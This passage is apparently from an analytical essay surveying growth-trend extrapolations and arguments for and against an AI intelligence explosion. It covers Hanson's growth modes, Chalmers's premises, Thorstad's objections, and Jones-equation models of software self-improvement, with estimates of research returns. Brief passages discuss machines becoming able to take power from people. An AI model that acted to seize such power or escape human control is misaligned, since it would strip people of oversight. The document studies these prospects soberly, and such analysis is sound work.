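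A population that grows this way reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve and announced that doomsday would fall on Friday, November 13, 2026. They chose the day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion.

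The formula had failed long before then. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing gap between the formula and the actual population to the late 1970s. With the original constants, the formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

Kremer's fuller model can account for the slowdown. In it, technology eventually advances faster than population can grow, so people become richer, and richer people have fewer children. United Nations projections show population growth continuing to slow. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) fitted these projections with a growth rate that falls from about 0.9% in 2025 to 0.5% in 2050.

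Economic growth stopped accelerating at about the same time. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* plots how long the world economy took to double at each date. For most of history, the doubling time shrank on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but the trend broke around 1960. A reader commenting on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* put growth in 1955 at just under 6% a year and said the rate had since fallen by almost half, although the economy had doubled four times.

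Those who still expect growth to accelerate reply that only one part of the process has failed. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, describes a loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Extra output no longer produces extra people, but if it could buy artificial researchers, the loop might start again. Kremer's data give some support to the idea that more researchers mean faster progress, but ancient population figures are not evidence about whether machines can do the research.

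### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson described long-run growth as a series of steps rather than the smooth acceleration Kremer described. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, last revised December 2000) divides two million years of economic history into periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson found that three of these modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted the data well. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains over the previous 550 million years.

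To extrapolate, we divide each doubling time by the next to see how much growth sped up, then assume the same speed-up happens once more, starting from the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 15 days |
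| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 16 days |

An economy that doubled every 16 days would become more than seven million times larger in a year. Hanson acknowledged that it is hard to see how this could happen, but argued that earlier transitions would have seemed just as far-fetched beforehand. He expected such growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

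The three answers are close together, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Hanson also fitted the same data with a sum of four exponentials, whose doubling times were 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. This version has as many adjustable parameters as the three-mode version and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Growth sped up between its modes by factors of about 267, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be three weeks, one year or four years. Hanson preferred the three-mode version and found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. An earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

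Even if the three-mode version is right, two speed-ups are a weak basis for predicting a third. If the speed-ups from hunting to farming and from farming to industry are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% range for the next doubling time runs from under an hour to about twelve years, which would be slower growth than in the industrial era. Including the speed-up from brain growth to hunting narrows the range to between three days and about eight weeks, but Hanson himself noted that brain growth isn't obviously growth in economic output.

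The starting point is uncertain too, because the economy has never sustained a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson's fit, made in 2000, treats the industrial mode as still arriving and has it overtake the older economy only in 2020. The fit implies that by then the world economy should have been growing by between 5% and 6% a year and still speeding up. According to Roodman, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, well below what the fit predicted. If we start from that 19-year doubling time, the speed-ups from the two economic transitions give a new doubling time of four to seven weeks instead of 9 to 16 days, which is still very fast.

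Hanson also tested the three-mode fit using only data up to 1900. It predicted that the economy would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. It put industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as before, but dated the transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

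Hanson's dates for the next transition vary just as widely. If industry produces as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting only each mode's growth while it dominates gives 2067 and 2075. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

### How good are the data?

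Kremer and Hanson tested acceleration on overlapping data. Kremer took most of his pre-1900 figures from one atlas of world population. DeLong (1998) turned population estimates, including the ones Kremer used, into estimates of world output, and Hanson fitted his modes to a version of DeLong's series with changes to the earliest part.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for the source of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data and found that the best-grounded series fit poorly with the idea that growth had always risen in proportion to the size of the economy. He accepted that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thought a one-off jump explained this at least as well as a trend thousands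 of years old.

Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found, because underestimating a population makes its later growth look too fast. That defense doesn't work for guesses shaped by a theory of how population grows. Kremer considered this possibility too, and judged that the atlas's compilers had a different theory from his.

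Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Garfinkel that figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but argued that even without them, growth was very slow in the distant past and clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He added that a model with several separate jumps has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better whether or not it is true.

The projected date also depends on the period chosen. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, extrapolating growth from about 500 to 1000 CE led to infinity around 2100, while extrapolating growth from 1300 to 1950 led to infinity in the late twentieth century.

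Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to account for this noise properly with a model that includes random shocks to growth. An epidemic, for example, can delay an invention by centuries. Fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, the model implies that a doubling of world output raises the growth rate by a little under half. It also implies that output becomes infinite, in a median year of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but he thinks that output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the human system might collapse if it exhausts something it needs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that such a curve may still fit well until growth nears its limits.

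In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman granted that growth might accelerate in episodes and that the episodes might all be over. When he fitted his own model only to data before 1700, it gave roughly a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. But he pointed out that Hanson's steps would still lead to a singularity if they continued. After a growth mode in which output doubles in days or weeks, the next revolution could arrive within days and begin a mode in which output doubles in seconds.

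Yakovenko's reassessment partly supports each side. In his fit, population growth was already accelerating from about 3000 BCE, but the steep curve that points to infinity applies only from about 1700 to 2000. He attributes that curve to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, an explanation that resembles Garfinkel's one-off jump. His estimates for ancient times are similarly uncertain, however. He also predicts that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. The United Nations figures that Zaccone and colleagues use reach that number in 2025 and 9.66 billion by 2050, so his peak looks doubtful, though the slowdown in growth is well established.

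### Who would carry the next stage

Growth history bears mainly on the speed claim. Growth rates have changed enormously at least once, so a century or two of steady growth in rich countries is poor evidence that much faster growth is impossible. Roodman argues that even someone who expects stagnation should give some weight to the longer record, and therefore to extreme outcomes. That record also includes the break around 1960, which shows that acceleration can end without a catastrophe.

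The claim that faster growth will lead to machine succession needs evidence beyond the growth trends. Hanson's economic series contains two transitions, and humans ran the economy before and after both. Farmers often took land from hunters, which was a disaster for many hunters, but the farmers were human too. Hanson's fit suggests that industry complemented farming much more than it displaced it.

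Only a longer series, such as Kurzweil's, includes points where one kind of thing replaced another as the fastest-changing on Earth. Even then, the older stages survived, since bacteria still thrive and human bodies consist of cells. Something can stop changing fastest without disappearing or even declining. Kurzweil expected the next stage to remain part of human civilization.

Hanson suggested computers that could replace most human labor as the cause of the next acceleration because he knew how quickly computers were improving. The growth curves don't show what the cause would be, and they would be equally compatible with some other invention or with people using much better tools.

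Zaccone and colleagues ask when humanoid robots could outnumber people. Their main scenario assumes about 10,000 robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050, all built by human-run industry. They also consider robots that help to build more robots, a process that would sustain itself only if they added new ones faster than old ones wore out. In an extreme version, robots match the human population by 2050. Zaccone and colleagues specify that equal numbers would not imply that robots had political power or goals of their own. For comparison, about 1.7 billion motor vehicles were in use in 2023, roughly one for every five people.

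## The argument that machines would design ever better machines

One possible cause of another acceleration in growth is the ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good imagined, which would outdo people at all intellectual work, including the design of machines. Good concluded that because it could design even better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The first part of this is hard to fault. If the machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design one better than itself. But a single improvement isn't an explosion. Good also needs several premises that he doesn't state:

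- People are able to build such a machine in the first place.
- Each machine improves on the last by a worthwhile amount, for many rounds.
- The rounds are short.
- Machines that are better designers are also better at other things that matter.
- The machines, or the people in charge of them, keep choosing to build successors and have the resources to do it.

A parody shows how much the argument depends on these premises. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), credits it to a teacher he met at a discussion in Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the pupils' brains eventually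 limit how much they can improve. If Good's argument is better than the parody, it is because an engineer can make a machine larger, make it faster or change how it works, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He distinguished human-level AI from AI that is more intelligent than any human, and both from superintelligence, which he placed as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are:

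1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI that surpasses every human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI that surpasses every human, superintelligence will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, though Chalmers thought years might be more realistic for the later steps. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters".

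For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He later put less weight on evolution, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never evolves elsewhere. In 2010 Chalmers said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, few critics base their case on denying the first premise.

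The second premise depends on how people create the first human-level AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software isn't either, because a more accurate copy only matches the original human more closely. Machine learning, which developers use to build today's systems, is extendible because they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It would be odd if evolution had stopped at or near the maximum possible intelligence, though an opponent could still say that human intelligence happens to lie there.

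The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they will never add up to more than about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument specifies a minimum gain per generation, so the gains can't shrink in this way. That is a fair defense of the logic, but it leaves open whether real machines would keep achieving the minimum. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries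 on his article had concentrated on it.

Chalmers defines defeaters as things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow because his conclusion would be almost empty if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater. Defeaters could include a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a lack of will. Governments might ban the research. Machines might decline to build successors because people designed them to decline, or because they saw that a successor would not serve their interests. They would also face their own alignment problem if they couldn't be sure a successor would share their goals.

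Chalmers considered lack of will the most likely obstacle, but was far from sure that it would prevent such machines from being built. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government would block such research, they agreed that it would not, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

### Reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. An AI system can use its thinking to get larger or faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more effectively. Yudkowsky asked how large the return on this investment is, and whether it stays large when the system reinvests it.

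He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor this average, called k, reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. It grew so slowly because it needed the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release late. If k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round adds.

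Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", progress takes exponentially more effort as it goes on, and millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would. In "intelligence combustion", AI behaves like the rest of the economy, which has always reinvested its gains and grown at a fairly steady rate. Growth therefore picks up gradually as machines do more of the work. In an intelligence explosion, returns are high and quick, because the AI can rewrite its software or get access to more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

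Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion. He argued that people have built on the gains from farming, science and computing but could never use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could improve its own equivalents. This is a real difference between AI and earlier technologies, and it answers the superteacher parody. It doesn't establish how large the returns would be, which Yudkowsky presented as an open problem.

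### When each gain is harder than the last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research in many fields to fishing in a pond, where anglers catch the easy fish first and the rest are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder for any researcher, however capable.

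That is probably right, but it isn't enough to prevent an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the problems get harder faster than the designers get better. Suppose a team spends twelve months building a machine that does ten times as much design work per month as the team did. That machine then works on another tenfold gain, and so does each later machine.

| Work needed for each tenfold gain, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first five gains | Total | Result |
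|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | About 23 months | Speeds up |
| 10 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | Holds steady |
| 20 times as much | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years | Fizzles |

In all three cases, each gain is much harder to find than the last. The cases correspond to values of about 1.4, 1 and 0.8 for r, the returns to research effort.

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many gains within 24 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The singularity disappears if every round also includes a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, because the intervals then become 15, 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.75 months and keep shrinking toward three. Progress still approaches a tenfold gain every three months.

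The bottom row is less reassuring than "fizzle" suggests, because even though progress keeps slowing down, after 31 years the machines do 100,000 times as much design work as the original team. The difficulty could also change. If the first few gains follow the top row and later ones the bottom row, designers become a thousand times better in 21 months, and the next gains take six months, a year and two years. Someone living through this would see an explosion, followed by a slowdown that came too late to matter much. Chalmers similarly says that his thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

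It still has to hold for that long, and Thorstad finds the evidence for this very thin. Chalmers's main example is that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat above average, helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the case is weak evidence that intelligence brings design ability. Both criticisms seem right.

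Thorstad's own example of computer chips is harder to interpret. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research. Over the same period, at a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. If chip designers had improved as fast as chips, their gains would have far exceeded the eighteenfold rise in difficulty. They didn't improve that fast, because people did most of the designing and better chips helped them only a little. So the history of chips shows that ideas get harder to find, but not what happens when the product of the research also does the research.

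Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. For the games, the linear result depends partly on the scale used. On the standard chess scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had warned that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds has a rescaled version on which it fails. The design work a machine does in a month is a better measure here, because it determines how soon the next gain arrives.

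Bottlenecks are another problem for the argument. If engineers can make nine tenths of a process almost instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. Yudkowsky usually answers that a clever agent, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, will look for a way around any obstacle. But he doesn't think this removes every delay. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to run experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up fiftyfold.

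### Intelligence as many abilities

An intelligence explosion seems to require that intelligence be a quantity that can increase. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any single quantity fits this description. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weigh these against each other. A system might rank above humans under one reasonable weighting and far below them under another. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman insight in some areas and, sometimes in the same field, mistakes that few people would make. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody thinks this proves that they can handle the range of situations an ordinary adult can.

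Chalmers had prepared for this objection by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument assumes that some ability, perhaps programming, amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. It also assumes that another ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises when the first one rises far enough. If both assumptions hold, both abilities will explode.

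This rescues the argument but weakens the conclusion, which is now only that machines would become far better at designing machines and at whatever improves along with that. To take power from people, they would also need to be good at things like running supply chains, winning negotiations or fighting wars, and the explosion would improve these abilities only if they rise with design ability. Chalmers replies that a good designer doesn't need these abilities itself, as long as it can build other systems that have them. That helps, though a designer might still need a great deal of information from the outside world to build a good negotiator. As he says, it is an open question how closely the different abilities go together.

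### Surroundings and culture

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky's point-by-point response, quotes the essay at length. Chollet's central claim is that intelligence doesn't reside in the brain alone. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up in the wild, away from other people, never develop human abilities, and that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve things in proportion to their scores. He also argued that no individual could build an AI from nothing, because that takes a whole civilization with its books, computers and mathematics. He concluded that a single AI would be no more able to build a better AI than any one of us is.

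He also cited a theorem which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky convincingly answers that this average includes worlds with no patterns, unlike ours. A simple rule for predicting coin flips can start at even odds and, after 150 heads and 75 tails, put the chance of another head at about two thirds. That rule is useful wherever coins have a stable bias. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which the rule can't, so the person is more general in a sense that matters in the real world, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general still.

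The argument from culture is more serious. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. Human masters learn from teachers and from a huge stock of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero used neither, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could get all the experience it needed from simulated games.

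AI research is partly like this. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can change an AI system, observe the result and keep what works, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive tests in the real world. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against the self-improvement loop itself than against the idea that the resulting machine would quickly master everything else.

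A machine can also learn from human culture. Chalmers told another critic, Francis Heylighen, that if a body and a society are essential to intelligence, engineers can give an AI both. Developers already train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, but Chan and colleagues expect new internet data to arrive too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Systems that learn from their own attempts at mathematics and programming depend less on human writing.

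Chollet also argued from how self-improving systems have behaved so far. Better factory robots help to make better factory robots, and science produces tools for more science, but he thought bottlenecks kept such systems to linear progress or an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he largely agreed about recent science, where physics arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half century. He blamed human bureaucracy and expected a single, unified agent to avoid the problem. He offered little evidence for this, and Thorstad's pond analogy explains the same slowdown without relying on bureaucracy.

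### Many tools and many minds

Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining AI was criticized by Vinge, accepts that AI speeds up AI research but thinks most people picture the process wrongly. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he describes a network of specialized tools and the people who use them, in contrast to the older image of a single machine rewriting itself. Researchers once had to work out by hand the mathematics for adjusting a neural network. Software such as Theano automated this, which opened the field to many more people and helped start the deep learning boom. Other tools now choose settings for training runs, search for better network designs and write faster code for chips. Removing one bottleneck helps only a little, but Drexler says that removing all of them would be a revolution.

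Drexler's account is compatible with Good's inference, because a loop of improvement can pass through many tools as well as through one mind. Yudkowsky explicitly included well-coordinated groups in his analysis. Drexler's account does bear on speed, since a loop that passes through people can go no faster than they do. It matters even more for who holds power, because a network of tools that people direct has no goals of its own, so rapid improvement need not end with a machine in charge. Drexler thinks that efforts to stop the network from collapsing into a single powerful agent are probably adequate, but he gives little argument for this.

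Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that intelligence has always been social. They trace earlier leaps to larger groups of primates, then to language, and later to writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian clerk who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy he helped run, but the system as a whole was in effect more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". They conclude that policies meant to prevent a single godlike machine may be aimed at something that will never exist.

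Their best evidence comes from inside AI models. Evans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before answering, produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that encouraging the debate makes them more accurate. Other models began to do this when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. These findings support the idea that good reasoning involves disagreement, but if anything they suggest that the disagreement doesn't have to involve people, because each debate took place inside one model.

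Larger societies of machines are possible too. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of AI agents and recursive self-improvement as separate routes to superintelligence that could operate at the same time.

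A larger group does not always think better. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. Machines that can copy themselves and exchange data directly might combine much better.

Evans and colleagues say that people will stay involved, and they propose institutions in which AI systems check one another, much as courts and legislatures do. This is a plan for organizing a society of people and machines, but their historical account gives no reason to think that such a society would keep people in important roles if machines could fill them better.

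### What only measurement can settle

Reasoning of this kind can show that an intelligence explosion is coherent, and it can refute some arguments that one is impossible. It can't show that one will happen, because that depends on several quantities:

- how much more work each gain takes than the one before
- how much more design work each improved system can do
- how long a round takes when researchers are plentiful
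- how much of the research has to wait for people, data or experiments
- which other abilities improve along with design ability, and by how much

Recent defenders of the argument have turned to these quantities. About half of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply to skeptics, covers evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur. Some of the most useful data is private. According to Chan and colleagues, estimating the returns to research effort well requires knowing how AI companies divide their research spending among human staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do research.

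## Mathematical models of self-improving AI and the data behind them

Better AI systems can do more research, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Most recent models of self-improvement compare these effects using an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### From Jones's equation to runaway growth

In Jones's equation, the rate of progress depends on how many people do research and on how much they have already discovered:

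dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The other two letters describe how research becomes less rewarding:

- λ measures how much researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number speeds up discovery by only about 52%, because some of them duplicate work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24%.

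Growth would keep slowing if the number of researchers stayed fixed, so Jones, like Kremer, relied on a growing population to supply more researchers.

To apply the equation to AI, let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems do with each unit of compute. Once machines do all the research, the workforce L equals compute C times efficiency A, or L = CA. Chan and colleagues reached their estimate of millions of artificial researchers in a similar way. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a run of up to eight hours, a human working day. If expert-level systems need no more compute than today's, OpenAI's compute could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Doubling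 software efficiency would double that number on the same chips.

Replacing L with CA gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

In a software-driven explosion C stays the same, so the outcome depends on the exponent of A, p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, then p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. This condition is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

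Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The first five take 4, 3.5, 3, 2.6 and 2.3 months, and infinitely many would take only about 31 months in total. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, r falls to 0.67 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The first five doublings, which raise efficiency 32-fold, then take 27 months instead of 15, and the next five take 54.

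We need p as well as r because r shows only whether growth runs away, not how quickly. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, r would still be 1.5, but p would be 1.02 and the model would take 24 years to reach infinity.

In this model, machines become more numerous or cheaper to run, but not necessarily more intelligent. Ord calls this a labor explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more capable. However, Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little.

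### Why the length of a round matters

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the researchers faster. In reality, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can speed up the next search. Ord showed that if the time this cycle takes, called the generation time, is fixed or can't fall below some minimum, a mathematical singularity is impossible, however large the gains are. Only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

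For example, suppose that every six months a system of capability A produces one of capability A + A². Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two years, but it is finite at every date. If the same rule is applied continuously instead of in six-month steps, capability reaches infinity after three months.

Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity. Rounds of self-improvement must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and capability must eventually pass every limit as the rounds continue. Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability enormously. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, so that their total length is finite,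 capability gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are enough to produce a singularity.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. In Ord's retelling, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ... adds up to four, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. In reality, the time per doubling probably can't shrink toward zero, because factories need time to produce each new generation of chips.

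A minimum generation time greatly changes the result when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. The table compares continuous improvement with improvement in three-month rounds, where the gain in each round depends on the software's efficiency at the start of that round.

| Software efficiency compared with the start | Continuous improvement | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 15 months | 21 months |
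| 1,000 times | 23 months | 36 months |
| 1 million times | 29 months | 51 months |
| 1 billion times | 30 months | 57 months |
| Infinite | 31 months | Never |

In the path Ord thinks most plausible, progress starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as machines shorten each round of improvement. It settles into fast but steady exponential growth once the rounds can't get any shorter, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. Ord doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring, because even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

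Growth without rounds can also be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity, for instance if the rate of progress is proportional to A times its logarithm. Ord found that Kurzweil preferred this version in 2003 because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Some measures of an AI system can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. For example, the time a system works between mistakes on a given kind of task becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, even if it is slow or can't do anything else.

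### Estimating the returns to research

Jones's equation also provides a way to measure r. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used the number of published papers to represent research effort in three fields, and took efficiency growth from estimates of how quickly each field's software had improved.

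Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The ranges for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards (0.38 to 2.71), both extend below 1.

Other estimates do little to reduce this uncertainty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the Forethought paper's range for r as 1 to 4, along with an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess.

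Counting language papers is a poor way to measure research effort because it misses work from other fields. Many language models use residual connections, for example, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute spending about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. But this method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

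Estimating r is also difficult because compute and software improved at the same time. Chan and colleagues point out that some advances, such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the gains attributed to researchers in an estimate of r may therefore have depended on more compute, and r would be lower if compute stopped growing. However, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these could raise r.

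### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation, using the three fields' average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r and p both about 1.39. They assumed that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, and between eight and nine doublings, the growth rate would be ten times its starting value, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

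The average λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery. Ord and Tadepalli both give 1 as the highest value the model allows. If we set λ to 1 and keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the main result still holds.

It also requires only a modest total improvement. By the time progress is ten times faster, software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that after full automation, efficiency could rise by a factor of a million to ten quadrillion before reaching its limits. Nobody has measured those limits, but the calculation would still hold if they were far lower.

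The model's final stages are less believable. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and the equation reaches infinity two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Economists have tested equations like this against growth of a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill add that the equation doesn't limit how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

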